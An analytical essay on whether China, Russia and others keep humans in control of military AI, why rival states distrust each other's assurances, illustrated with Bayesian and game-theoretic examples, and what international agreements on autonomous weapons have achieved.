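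The PLA requested AI for use on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks. Many of the requests were aimed at American strengths, particularly at sea. Some were for ways to recognise submarines by sound or to improve the homing of torpedoes. Another was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The PLA also requested software to predict political unrest from news and social media, and a library of fake video and audio.

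Most of the targeting requests were about finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few were about assessing damage afterwards. American forces use software for the same tasks. The researchers report little about the steps in between, when someone chooses a weapon and fires it.

The requests studied do not show that the PLA leaves those steps to people. The researchers largely set aside requests for robotics and autonomous vehicles, which are the most likely to involve machines that fire by themselves, and plan to analyse them separately. They also had no classified documents and found no requests for major weapons systems. The Chinese word for "target" can mean any object that a sensor detects, so some of the space "targeting" may be surveillance.

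Budgets were mostly small and deadlines were often only three to six months away, so many of the projects were probably experiments. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether any worked or reached military units. The requests are no longer online, and the researchers withheld citations to individual documents because the documents are sensitive, so others would find it difficult to check their interpretation.

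Other evidence shows that the PLA does more than request AI technology. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Army to Rival the US* reports that an earlier CSET study covered 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded to 1,560 organisations in the same two years. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that Probasco and colleagues have also found tests of AI for uncrewed combat vehicles. In September 2025 China paraded uncrewed ground vehicles, drones and autonomous combat aircraft designed to accompany piloted jets, but the parade did not show what the aircraft's software may do without permission.

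Coffman told Task & Purpose that China aims to replace humans with AI. The procurement documents give this some support, since the PLA hopes decision-support systems will make up for what it sees as weaknesses in its officers. But most of the systems CSET describes would replace analysis by a commander's staff and leave approval to the commander. The commander may still have little real choice, as can happen in American headquarters.

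China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is almost no combat record to compare with any of this.

### Why China might be cautious

Chinese officers and engineers have written openly about the obstacles to using AI in war. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* covers 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers and researchers, defence engineers and academics. The experts saw AI as a chance for the PLA to catch up with or overtake the American military, but many feared that it was behind in developing and fielding the technology.

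Officers who expect a system to fail have the same practical reason as American commanders to keep a person in charge of it, though that is not a rule. The articles are also old for this field. The PLA has since begun adopting commercial large language models, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

The Communist Party has a more lasting reason for caution. The PLA is the Party's army, and Metcalf suggested in The Decoder that algorithms could weaken the Party's control over it. The 2025 white paper fits this reading. It says the purpose of human control is to prevent "unauthorized actions", which sounds more like a concern about obedience than about the people a weapon might kill.

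The Chinese Communist Party's interest in keeping control of its weapons makes it unlikely that China would deliberately deploy one that nobody could recall. That interest is a much weaker reason to expect a junior officer to approve each shot, because a leadership that doubts its officers' judgment might prefer a machine that carries out its orders exactly.

### What Russia means by human control

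Russia accepts human control in principle but defines it very broadly. In 2021 it said it was committed to human control over autonomous weapons, no matter how advanced they become. It has also insisted that each state should decide what form that control takes.

In its 2025 submission to the UN, Russia listed ways for humans to control a weapon. They include intervening in time, such as by switching the weapon off, and limiting its types of target, where it operates or for how long. The list also includes testing, operator training, and control over the production and disposal of parts. By this standard, humans would have some control over a well-made drone even if nobody could contact it after launch.

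In the same submission, Russia calls for a control system that lets a human operator "or the upper-level control system" intervene to change how the weapon operates. Russia does not specify that the upper-level system must include a person.

Russia rejects "meaningful human control", a phrase that supporters of a treaty often use, on the grounds that it has no general relation to law. In a working paper in June, the Russian Federation (2026) also objected to discussing "reliability", among other concepts, because it was subjective. Yet the same paper lists increasing a system's reliability first among ways to maintain human control. A concept too subjective for an international rule would also be a weak basis for Russia's own promise to maintain that control.

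Much of this resembles American policy, since Directive 3000.09 also relies on testing, training and limits on time and area. But the directive is public and identifies the officials who must approve a weapon. Russia told the UN that its armed forces had adopted a "Concept" for AI weapons in 2022. It gave the document's title but did not describe its contents. In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Mako describes the Concept as internal guidelines for human accountability.

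Russia argues that existing law is sufficient and that new bans would be premature. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the newspaper Kommersant that Moscow fears that restrictions aimed at "killer robots" would also cover highly automated weapons already in service. Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* reports that he saw similar arguments, with different emphases, in the American and Israeli positions. The concern is reasonable, since a warship's defences can meet the definition of an autonomous weapon.

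At the start of the November 2026 conference, Russia blocked the agenda over the role of observers, such as the European Union and campaign groups. No other state supported its demand that observers speak only at the end, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation deliberately stalled, while the Americans looked for consensus.

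Opposing a treaty does not by itself show that a country has no limits on AI in weapons, because by that standard the United States would have none either. The United States and Russia both voted against the UN resolution in October. RBC-Ukraine also reported that American and Russian delegations had removed from a draft UN text a requirement that a person check targets selected by AI before a strike.

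### Russian drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides far better evidence about Russia than is available about China. Mako wrote in April 2026 that machine vision helped Russian drones navigate and recognise targets, but that humans still made the final decision to attack. Many Russian drones are clearly under human control, because a jam-resistant fibre-optic cable connects them to an operator who sees the drone's view and can break off an attack until the last moment.

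Operators have used this control to hunt civilians. The Lieber Institute cites UN and Human Rights Watch investigations that found widespread and systematic attacks, including deliberate targeting. Civilian casualties from short-range drones in the war rose by 120 per cent in 2025, to 577 killed and 3,288 injured. In the deliberate attacks, a person watched the victims on a screen and chose to kill them, so a promise of human control would not have protected them even if Russia had kept it.

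There is much less evidence of drones that attack without an operator. The strongest case is the drone, apparently without an antenna, that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, after Mako's article appeared. Later accounts conflict. DPA, the German news agency, reported in November that experts saw no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, according to IBTimes UK. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that activists believed armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in some cases, but not widely.

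These accounts may differ partly because people require different proof. Someone who wants proof that a drone selected its own target would need to examine its software. Russia has probably used drones that nobody could call back, but their use seems to have been limited, and how they chose their targets remains uncertain.

Whether the Zaporizhzhia drone broke Russian policy is also unclear. It is hard to reconcile with Russia's statement that a person or a higher-level system should be able to intervene. But if its makers limited its flight time and the kinds of target it could attack, Russia could claim that these limits were a form of human control, and a policy flexible enough to allow that claim is very difficult to break.

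### Iran and North Korea

Coffman also named Iran and North Korea, but there is much less information about them. The Straits Times reports that North Korea voted against the UN resolution in October 2026 and boasted the next month of a new torpedo system that uses AI. Torpedoes have homed in on ships by sound since the Second World War, so the mention of AI does not show how autonomous the new system is.

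Iran abstained on the resolution. The Guardian later listed Iran and China among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to support one. An abstention and a friendly remark are weak evidence of how Iran's forces use drones. Both countries may want to remove people from lethal decisions, as Coffman said, but there is too little public evidence to judge.

### Weaker, less visible or less well enforced?

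The available documents are too different to easily show that Chinese and Russian rules are weaker than American ones. Directive 3000.09 gives instructions to American forces. China's papers are diplomatic proposals to other governments, and the PLA may or may not have its own directive. Russia apparently has one, but most of its contents are not public.

China and Russia have accepted a stronger legal duty on weapon reviews than the United States, because both belong to the 1977 protocol that requires them and the United States never joined it. But the protocol does not require a state to share the results, as Russia pointed out in its June paper. Mako finds that China reveals very little about its reviews, and that other major powers also share little about the autonomous weapons they are building.

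The evidence that their rules are less visible is much stronger. Auditors and a court case have revealed some of what American forces do with AI. China and Russia have nothing comparable that outsiders can rely on. Foreigners would therefore be less likely to hear about problems in Chinese or Russian forces, though this does not prove that more goes wrong there.

The two countries differ most in enforcement. Russia says the law of war is all the regulation autonomous weapons need, but its forces have repeatedly broken that law with human-piloted drones. This is good reason to doubt any Russian promise about weapons, with or without AI. The same conclusion would be unfair to China, which has not used such weapons in a comparable war. The PLA might follow Meng's principle strictly, or drop it on the first day of a war over Taiwan.

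American officials therefore have strong grounds for distrusting Russia and much weaker grounds for their certainty about China. China could give them better evidence by publishing who in the PLA must approve an autonomous weapon, on what conditions, and whether the PLA has ever rejected one.

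## Why does each side believe its own promises and doubt the other's?

Chinese officials talk about American military AI much as American officials talk about China's. On 11 March 2026 a reporter asked Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, about reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Jiang warned that "a dystopia depicted in the American film The Terminator could one day come true", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits in war* (2026). He also objected to giving algorithms power over life and death, and said China had always held that people should stay in charge of military AI, according to a bilingual transcript on the Chinese site QQ News. Adm. Paparo made much the same two claims with the countries reversed.

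Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, was harsher at a conference in Malaysia that September. *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) reports that he accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI" and said China would never let any country dominate the technology and would keep strengthening its own position. Gao does not speak for the Chinese military, but his reasoning resembles Paparo's, in that both argue their own side needs more AI because the rival is unrestrained.

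In Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a more careful Chinese critique, Zhang Aoran complains that the phrase "appropriate levels" of human judgment in Directive 3000.09 is too open to interpretation. Zhang also argues that the Pentagon weakened each AI company's power to insist on its own limits by signing up eight of them for its classified networks. Google's contract reportedly rules out autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but it gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions.

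Zhang also cites a May 2026 Senate hearing at which Emil Michael, who had said the adversary "has no rules", admitted that American policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating". The administration was then asking Congress to raise one autonomous weapons budget from $225 million to $55 billion. A Chinese official could reasonably give more weight to that request than to an admiral's assurance. However, Zhang examines the PLA much less closely and never asks who in it must approve an autonomous weapon.

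Most of the evidence that the distrust is mutual comes from Chinese sources, and Russia fits the pattern less well. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's academy, saw American arguments against new rules as similar to Moscow's, which is a comparison more than an accusation.

In 1961, after a visit to the Soviet Union, the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner used the phrase "mirror image" to describe how Soviets and Americans held similarly distorted views of each other. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes the same pattern between the United States and China, each of which accuses the other of expansionism and escalation. But these matching accusations need not be equally wrong, since one or both states may be dangerous.

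### What officials can see

Officials could trust their own side's promises and doubt the other's without any prejudice. An American official can watch lawyers review a weapon, sit in on the decision to approve it and meet the officers who will use it. To judge the PLA, the same official must rely on position papers, old procurement notices and whatever intelligence agencies can collect. Chinese officials have a similar advantage in judging their own forces. Abbe adds that few Americans speak a Chinese language and that travel between the two countries has fallen since 2020, so even casual observation is rarer.

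Officials also have incomplete knowledge of how their own side uses military AI. The commanders who planned to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026 did not know at first that AI had generated the report they had. Senior officials see the rules and approvals but may hear about failures late or never.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much the quality of evidence matters. Suppose an American official gives even odds that a rival is restrained, meaning that it keeps people in charge of attacks. The rival then declares that it does. If 95% of restrained states would make this declaration, and 90% of unrestrained ones would too because it is easy and looks good, then out of 100 states of each kind, 185 would make it, and 95 of those would be restrained. The chance that the rival is restrained is therefore 95 out of 185, or about 51%.

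Now suppose that inspectors visit instead and find nothing wrong. A restrained state passes 95% of the time, failing occasionally because of muddled records, while an unrestrained one passes 30% of the time. The official's belief that the state is restrained should rise to 95 out of 125, or 76%. The table also covers a failed inspection and two officials who begin with firmer opinions.

| Evidence | How often a restrained state produces it | How often an unrestrained state produces it | Belief that began at 10% | Belief that began at 50% | Belief that began at 90% |
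|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 95% | 90% | 10% | 51% | 90% |
| Clean inspection | 95% | 30% | 26% | 76% | 97% |
| Failed inspection | 5% | 70% | 1% | 7% | 39% |

These percentages are illustrative. A declaration barely changes anyone's estimate because both kinds of state make one about equally often. A failed inspection changes the undecided official's estimate more than a clean one does, so some readiness to believe bad news is reasonable. People who interpret evidence the same way can also end up further apart. The officials who began at 10% and 50% were 40 points apart before the clean inspection and are 50 points apart after it.

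The declaration is cheap talk, a statement that a dishonest state can make as easily as an honest one. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021) explains that a speaker cannot credibly reveal private information to listeners who know that the speaker has a reason to misrepresent it. Adm. Bradley's promise of a human in the loop and Meng Xiangqing's promise of human control are cheap talk, though both men may be sincere.

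A costly signal is an act that a state planning to break its word would find too damaging to imitate, because it would lose more than an honest state would. A military parade costs honest and dishonest governments the same amount, so it is not evidence of good faith. Admitting inspectors can be a costly signal because an honest government gives up only some secrets, while a dishonest one also risks being caught.

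### Why two states that want restraint may not get it

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure, so they respond with similar steps. If the PLA speeds up its targeting because it fears American AI, American officers see this and speed up theirs too, even if neither side wants a war or an advantage.

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd builds a theory of trust around this problem. He defines trust as a belief that the other side "prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own cooperation" (quoted in Wheeler 2008), and mistrust as a belief that it would rather exploit that cooperation. By this definition, an American admiral could dislike nearly everything about China's government and still trust China, as long as the admiral thought China would rather both sides held back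 than take advantage of American restraint.

A simple game shows how much trust restraint requires. Suppose a navy values the possible outcomes like this:

- **4** if both sides hold back
- **3** if only the rival holds back
- **2** if neither does
- **0** if only the navy itself does

This navy deserves trust because it prefers mutual restraint to taking advantage of a restrained rival, but it does not know what the rival will do. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* to the navy, and not holding back is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds.

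If the navy uses the earlier percentages as its estimate of *p*, a declaration that leaves it 51% confident is not enough, but a clean inspection that leaves it 76% confident is. The threshold rises if being the only restrained side could mean losing a war. The navy might then value that outcome at −4 instead of 0 and need to be about 86% confident, so the same clean inspection would not be enough. This may be why Paparo worried so much about holding back alone.

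Even if the rival wants mutual restraint, it will hold back only if it is confident enough that the navy will too. That confidence depends partly on what the rival thinks the navy believes about it. Two trustworthy states can therefore end up in a race because each doubts the other.

In Kydd's models, states that only want security can fall into a hostile spiral by mistake, but a spiral is far more likely when at least one of them wants to exploit the other. He interpreted the start of the Cold War that way, with a security-minded United States facing a suspicious and possibly expansionist Soviet Union. His work gives some support to American officials who believe that hostility is usually more than a misunderstanding, but it does not establish whether China today resembles the Soviet Union of the 1940s.

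His account of the Cold War's end depends on costly signals. Mikhail Gorbachev took dramatic steps to disengage from Europe, many without waiting for a Western response. An expansionist leader would not have taken those steps, so they eventually persuaded even very suspicious observers.

Wheeler, drawing on the philosopher Martin Hollis, doubts that theories like Kydd's explain trust at all. He argues that trust requires people to be willing to give up chances to exploit others, which actors who care only about their own benefit can never do. This is a good objection if trust means a moral relationship. But for limits on weapons, a reliable forecast of what a rival wants would be useful even without such a relationship, and evidence can support or undermine a forecast.

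### Experiments on double standards

The explanations so far apply even if everyone interprets evidence correctly. Psychologists have tested whether people judge the same act or text differently depending on whose it is.

In research published in 1965, Stuart Oskamp found that American university students applied a double standard to similar or identical actions by the United States and the Soviet Union. *U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* (1992) repeated his study with American and French-Canadian students. Its parallel questionnaires about the two superpowers combined Oskamp's statements that still applied with some newer ones. Both groups showed a double standard, and the Americans' was more pronounced. Gender, education and party mostly made no significant difference.

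The Canadians are more interesting because they were not judging their own country. Loyalty to an ally may explain their answers, but they may also have thought that the Soviet Union had worse aims. Judging identical acts differently can be fair, because a missile base is more alarming if its owner is more likely to use it.

Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, came closer to isolating bias, because they kept the text the same and changed only its supposed author. They ran three studies:

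1. **An Israeli plan.** Israeli Jews evaluated a real plan written by Israelis. They liked it less when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians than when they attributed it to Israel's government.
2. **A Palestinian plan.** Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both thought less of it when they believed that it came from the other side.
3. **The meaning of the terms.** The researchers examined whether people marked a rival's proposal down partly because they understood its terms differently.

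Attitudes mattered as well as nationality. When a proposal supposedly came from a dovish Israeli government, Arabs and Jewish hawks saw it as relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not.

This tendency is called reactive devaluation, and some of it may be sensible. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that someone unsure what a proposal is worth can reasonably treat an opponent's support for it as information. A rival may have noticed a loophole. American diplomats had good reason to look for one in China's proposal to ban only weapons with five features, and the proposal did contain a loophole.

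But the same habit could mislead them about ordinary language, such as the passages on testing and training in Directive 3000.09 and Russia's submission to the UN. An American reader might see prudent engineering in the directive and evasion in the submission. Russia's conduct in Ukraine justifies doubting that Russia will keep its word, but does not change what the submission says.

In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran two survey experiments on the American public to study costly signals, using the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. Theories of signalling generally assume that a costly signal means the same thing to everyone who sees it. In these experiments, the people who needed reassurance least, roughly the doves, were the most likely to change their minds, so costly signals pushed opinion further apart.

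Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated skepticism, the tendency to dismiss information that conflicts with one's wider beliefs. They may be right, but a widening gap is not enough to prove it, since the gap between two of the officials in the table widened when they simply applied Bayes' rule. It would be stronger evidence if hawks gave the same signal less weight than doves did, after accounting for each group's starting beliefs.

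*Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of the US public, found a similar imbalance between good and bad news. People took mobilising a small part of an army as credible evidence of aggression, but did not see removing even a large part as conciliatory. Some of this caution is reasonable, because a government can send troops back. Still, a rival might have to do far more to reassure Americans than to frighten them.

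Asking people to imagine the other side's position may not help. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran matching survey experiments in China and the United States. They found thinking consistent with the security dilemma in both countries, especially among Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed people's policy preferences, often towards escalation, perhaps because people who imagine the other side's fear conclude that it is about to attack.

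### Do officials think like students and survey respondents?

The participants in these studies were not deciding whether to field a weapon. Officials who make such decisions have secret intelligence, professional training and more time to think about a rival than a student filling out a questionnaire, so one might expect them to be less biased.

The best general evidence suggests that the difference between political elites and ordinary citizens is often small. In a 2022 study, Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both groups. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) report in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* that, after a correction for the false positives that so many comparisons would produce, the two groups responded significantly differently in only 19 pairs, or 11.7%. They found that this result survived many robustness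 tests.

That is a good reason not to dismiss studies of the public, but it does not prove that officials think the same way. Samples of politicians are usually small, so they can miss a real difference between politicians and the public. "Political elites" also might not include admirals, let alone PLA officers.

A survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, gives more direct evidence about costly signals. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found that these signals affected how both leaders and the public judged an adversary's resolve, or willingness to stand firm. Leaders differed considerably in how credible they found the signals, and the differences followed their foreign policy attitudes rather than their military or political experience. The study concerned resolve rather than restraint, but it gives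 reason to doubt that experience removes bias.

Using committees may not remove the bias against a rival's promises either. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer et al., 2022) reports three large experiments in which groups were as prone as individuals to several biases, including reactive devaluation. *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025) found in a further experiment that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and revised them less when given new information. These findings are at most suggestive about a Pentagon review board, which has expert staff and formal procedures that the groups lacked.

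### Are closed states harder to trust for good reason?

A strong objection to these psychological explanations is that Americans may distrust China more than they distrust their own country because reporters, auditors and courts make the United States easier to check. For example, soon after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) publicly questioned whether the military's use of AI was effective, safe and lawful.

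Zhang's article supports this reply, perhaps unintentionally. It builds a detailed case against American practice from Pentagon press releases, news reports and Senate testimony. An American analyst could not build such a case against the PLA from similar sources, and even CSET had to rely on procurement documents.

The absence of a scandal is also stronger evidence of restraint in an open society than in a closed one. Suppose journalists, auditors and courts would expose half of the unrestrained states with open societies but only 5% of those with closed ones, and would never wrongly accuse a restrained state. If no scandal appears, an observer who began at even odds should become 67% confident that the open state is restrained, but only 51% confident that the closed one is.

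American institutions have publicly reported failures they discovered, and a Chinese official who reads these reports has good reason to think less of American restraint. But because nobody hears about the PLA's failures, a careless reader in Beijing could conclude that the PLA behaves better.

The United States is also less open on this subject than on most. Zhang notes that classified networks keep out researchers, reporters and even some members of Congress, and that non-disclosure clauses may stop companies from explaining how the armed forces use their models. Congress, the courts and procurement rules provide some oversight, but Zhang finds limits in each. For example, Congress often learns of events after the fact, and courts deal mainly with companies' rights and administrative procedure. A foreign government learns little from any of them about who approved a particular strike. Openness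 does not ensure belief either. The Soviet Union misread the American renunciation of biological weapons, even though it was genuine.

The argument from openness therefore justifies much of the American doubt about China, since outsiders cannot see what happens inside the PLA. It does not justify the claim that China has no guardrails. The PLA's secrecy is poor evidence that it breaks its promises, because it is secretive about most things and would probably be nearly as secretive if it kept them all.

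### How to tell sound distrust from bias

Institutional differences can explain why American officials are more confident about their own forces than about China's, and why outsiders can examine American claims more closely, but not why people hold a belief despite evidence against it. Lt. Gen. Moore's appeal to a "Judeo-Christian society" looks more like bias, because he infers behaviour from character without examining how either military approves weapons. Abbe reports that American observers tend to explain ambiguous behaviour by the actor's fixed traits, while East Asian observers consider a wider range of causes. Even so, Abbe finds that Chinese observers view the United States more negatively than Americans view China.

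A third possibility is that some officials are exaggerating. An admiral who wants more computing power and an analyst defending China's AI programme both benefit if the rival seems unrestrained. Their speeches are therefore weak evidence of their own beliefs, as well as of their countries' weapons. Private intelligence assessments would be better evidence of what governments think.

Researchers could test for bias by showing officials the same clearly worded weapons policy under either an American or a Chinese flag and asking whether the text requires a person to approve each attack. If the answers changed with the flag, neither secrecy nor the country's record could easily explain the difference. Asking only whether the country would follow the policy would not be enough, because the flag is legitimate evidence about that.

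In another test, officials on both sides would write down, before an inspection, how likely a restrained state and an unrestrained state would each be to pass. Bayes' rule would then determine how much each result should change their estimate of the chance that the rival is restrained. An official who had accepted the percentages in the table, started with an estimate of 50% and kept it after the rival passed would have to explain why. New information about how the rival had fooled the inspectors would be a good reason, but deciding only after seeing the result that inspections prove nothing would not.

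A simpler comparison would be with how American officials view friendly states. Egypt is an American partner, but it is much less open to outside scrutiny than the United States. If American officials doubt China's promises about military AI because China is secretive, they should doubt the same promises from Egypt nearly as much, allowing for differences in how the two countries have behaved. If they readily believed Egypt, their distrust of China would come more from rivalry than from secrecy.

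## What have rival states agreed on so far, and what can it achieve without inspections?

Since 2023, the United States, China and Russia have had several chances to promise one another restraint in military AI, but they have seldom endorsed the same text. None of the resulting texts assigns anyone to check whether states comply.

### The Political Declaration

In February 2023 the US State Department launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which it called "non-legally binding guidelines", according to MeriTalk. States that endorse it agree that military AI must comply with international law and stay within a responsible human chain of command. They should also review new weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their service, and be able to switch off any that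 behave in unintended ways. An early version also called for human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but the final text of November 2023 leaves that out.

Most of this was already American policy, so endorsing it required little of Washington. Vergun reported in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* that 47 states had endorsed it by that November. China and Russia were not among the early endorsers. In *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI*, DailyAI guessed that they objected more to who wrote it than to its content. Each endorsing state judges its own compliance.

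The Trump administration's support for the Declaration is doubtful. It does not appear to have withdrawn the American endorsement, but it has little need to, since the Declaration is not binding. In December 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI, and in February 2026 it declined to sign a summit document that covered some of the same ground. Foreign governments would be unwise to treat the Declaration as current American policy. Directive 3000.09, which American forces must follow, is a better guide.

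### Three summits, fewer signatures

A separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, or REAIM, began at The Hague, also in February 2023. The United States and China signed that first summit's "call to action", but the hosts had not invited Russia. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore (2026), reports more than 50 endorsing countries, while South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reports more than 60. Human rights experts complained that the text did not address AI-guided drones.

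At Seoul in 2024, more than 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action". The United States was one of them, but China was not.

The third summit, at A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, won less support. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed on the day, according to The Sun. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later listed 45. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not on the list. In *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Waldersee (2026) reported that delegates told Reuters tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitate. That tension may explain some of the missing signatures, but it is unlikely to explain China's.

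The document sets out 20 principles, which Digital Pakistan says cover human responsibility for weapons, clear command structures, risk assessments and training. Ukraine signed it while its defence industry was trying to develop swarms of autonomous drones. The principles allow this if someone remains responsible for the swarm, which shows how permissive they are. RSIS doubts there will be a fourth summit.

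### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

China, Russia and the United States belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so any party can block a proposal.

At the 2021 review conference, most parties wanted to negotiate new law. In *Killer Robots* (2021), Human Rights Watch blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing those negotiations. The American delegation suggested spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct instead, but the idea won little support.

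Two years later the parties told a group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group finished in September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that its text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, restricts systems that cannot comply with the law, and affirms that compliance requires human control and judgment. Because the group worked by consensus, the American, Chinese and Russian governments could each have blocked that last statement. None did, which is about as close as they have come to a common position on these weapons.

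The states reached agreement partly by removing material from the text. Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes, and the final version doesn't mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Traceability matters most for verification, because nobody can show that a person approved an attack without being able to reconstruct how the weapon came to attack that target.

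By then 76 states wanted to negotiate a binding treaty, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations at the November 2026 review conference. The United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*.

The conference agreed to two more years of work. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". Beatrice Fihn, a campaigner for international law, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Both descriptions are fair, because the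 parties have moved from discussing elements to drafting an instrument but still have no rule against which anyone could check compliance. Procedural disputes also kept them from reviewing how well states had carried out the existing convention.

General Assembly resolutions are not binding, but they need only a majority to pass, so the votes reveal more about what each state wants. The American position has changed. In 2023, an Assembly committee approved its first resolution on these weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it and China abstained, but the United States neither opposed it nor abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In October 2026, the United States joined Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea in voting against the call for negotiations.

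A broader resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5 in December 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. In practice it only arranged informal exchanges in Geneva, yet the United States and Russia, but not China, voted against it.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Washington they set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said the two militaries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communication. Trump was less enthusiastic about sharing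 technology, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The outcome of the Shenzhen meeting sounds more like a restraint. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes both versions.

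Taken literally, the first promise would cover a ship's automatic missile defences, which neither navy is likely to give up. The second would be almost impossible to break, because governments do not launch major operations without a human involved. A drone that chose its own victims in a small skirmish would break the first promise but comply with the second.

No written statement from the meeting includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work. By contrast, both governments included their 2024 agreement to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in their written accounts, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an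 American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommends.

The table shows how rarely the three powers have been on the same side.

| Text | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Wrote it; present standing unclear | Not an early endorser | Not an early endorser |
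| The Hague, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Not invited |
| Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN experts' text, September 2026 | Accepted, after weakening it | Accepted | Accepted, after weakening it |
| UN call for negotiations, October 2026 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Agreed, according to Bessent | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not a party |

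### How the Incidents at Sea Agreement worked

Rivals can sometimes change each other's behaviour without inspectors, as the American and Soviet navies did from 1972. In the 1960s their ships and aircraft often harassed one another. The destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in May 1967. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. In May 1972 the US Navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet navy's commander, Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow.

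The agreement set rules for warships and military aircraft that met on or over the high seas:

- Ships had to stay far enough apart to avoid a collision, and a ship shadowing another could not endanger or embarrass it.
- Crews could not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges.
- Pilots had to approach with caution and could not stage mock attacks or perform aerobatics over ships.
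- Each side had to announce activities that might endanger ships or aircraft, as a rule three to five days ahead.
- The navies had to exchange information about collisions and other incidents through their attachés in Moscow and Washington.

The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet, the weapons aboard or where ships could sail. It left the question of whether to set fixed minimum distances to a later committee, which never settled on any.

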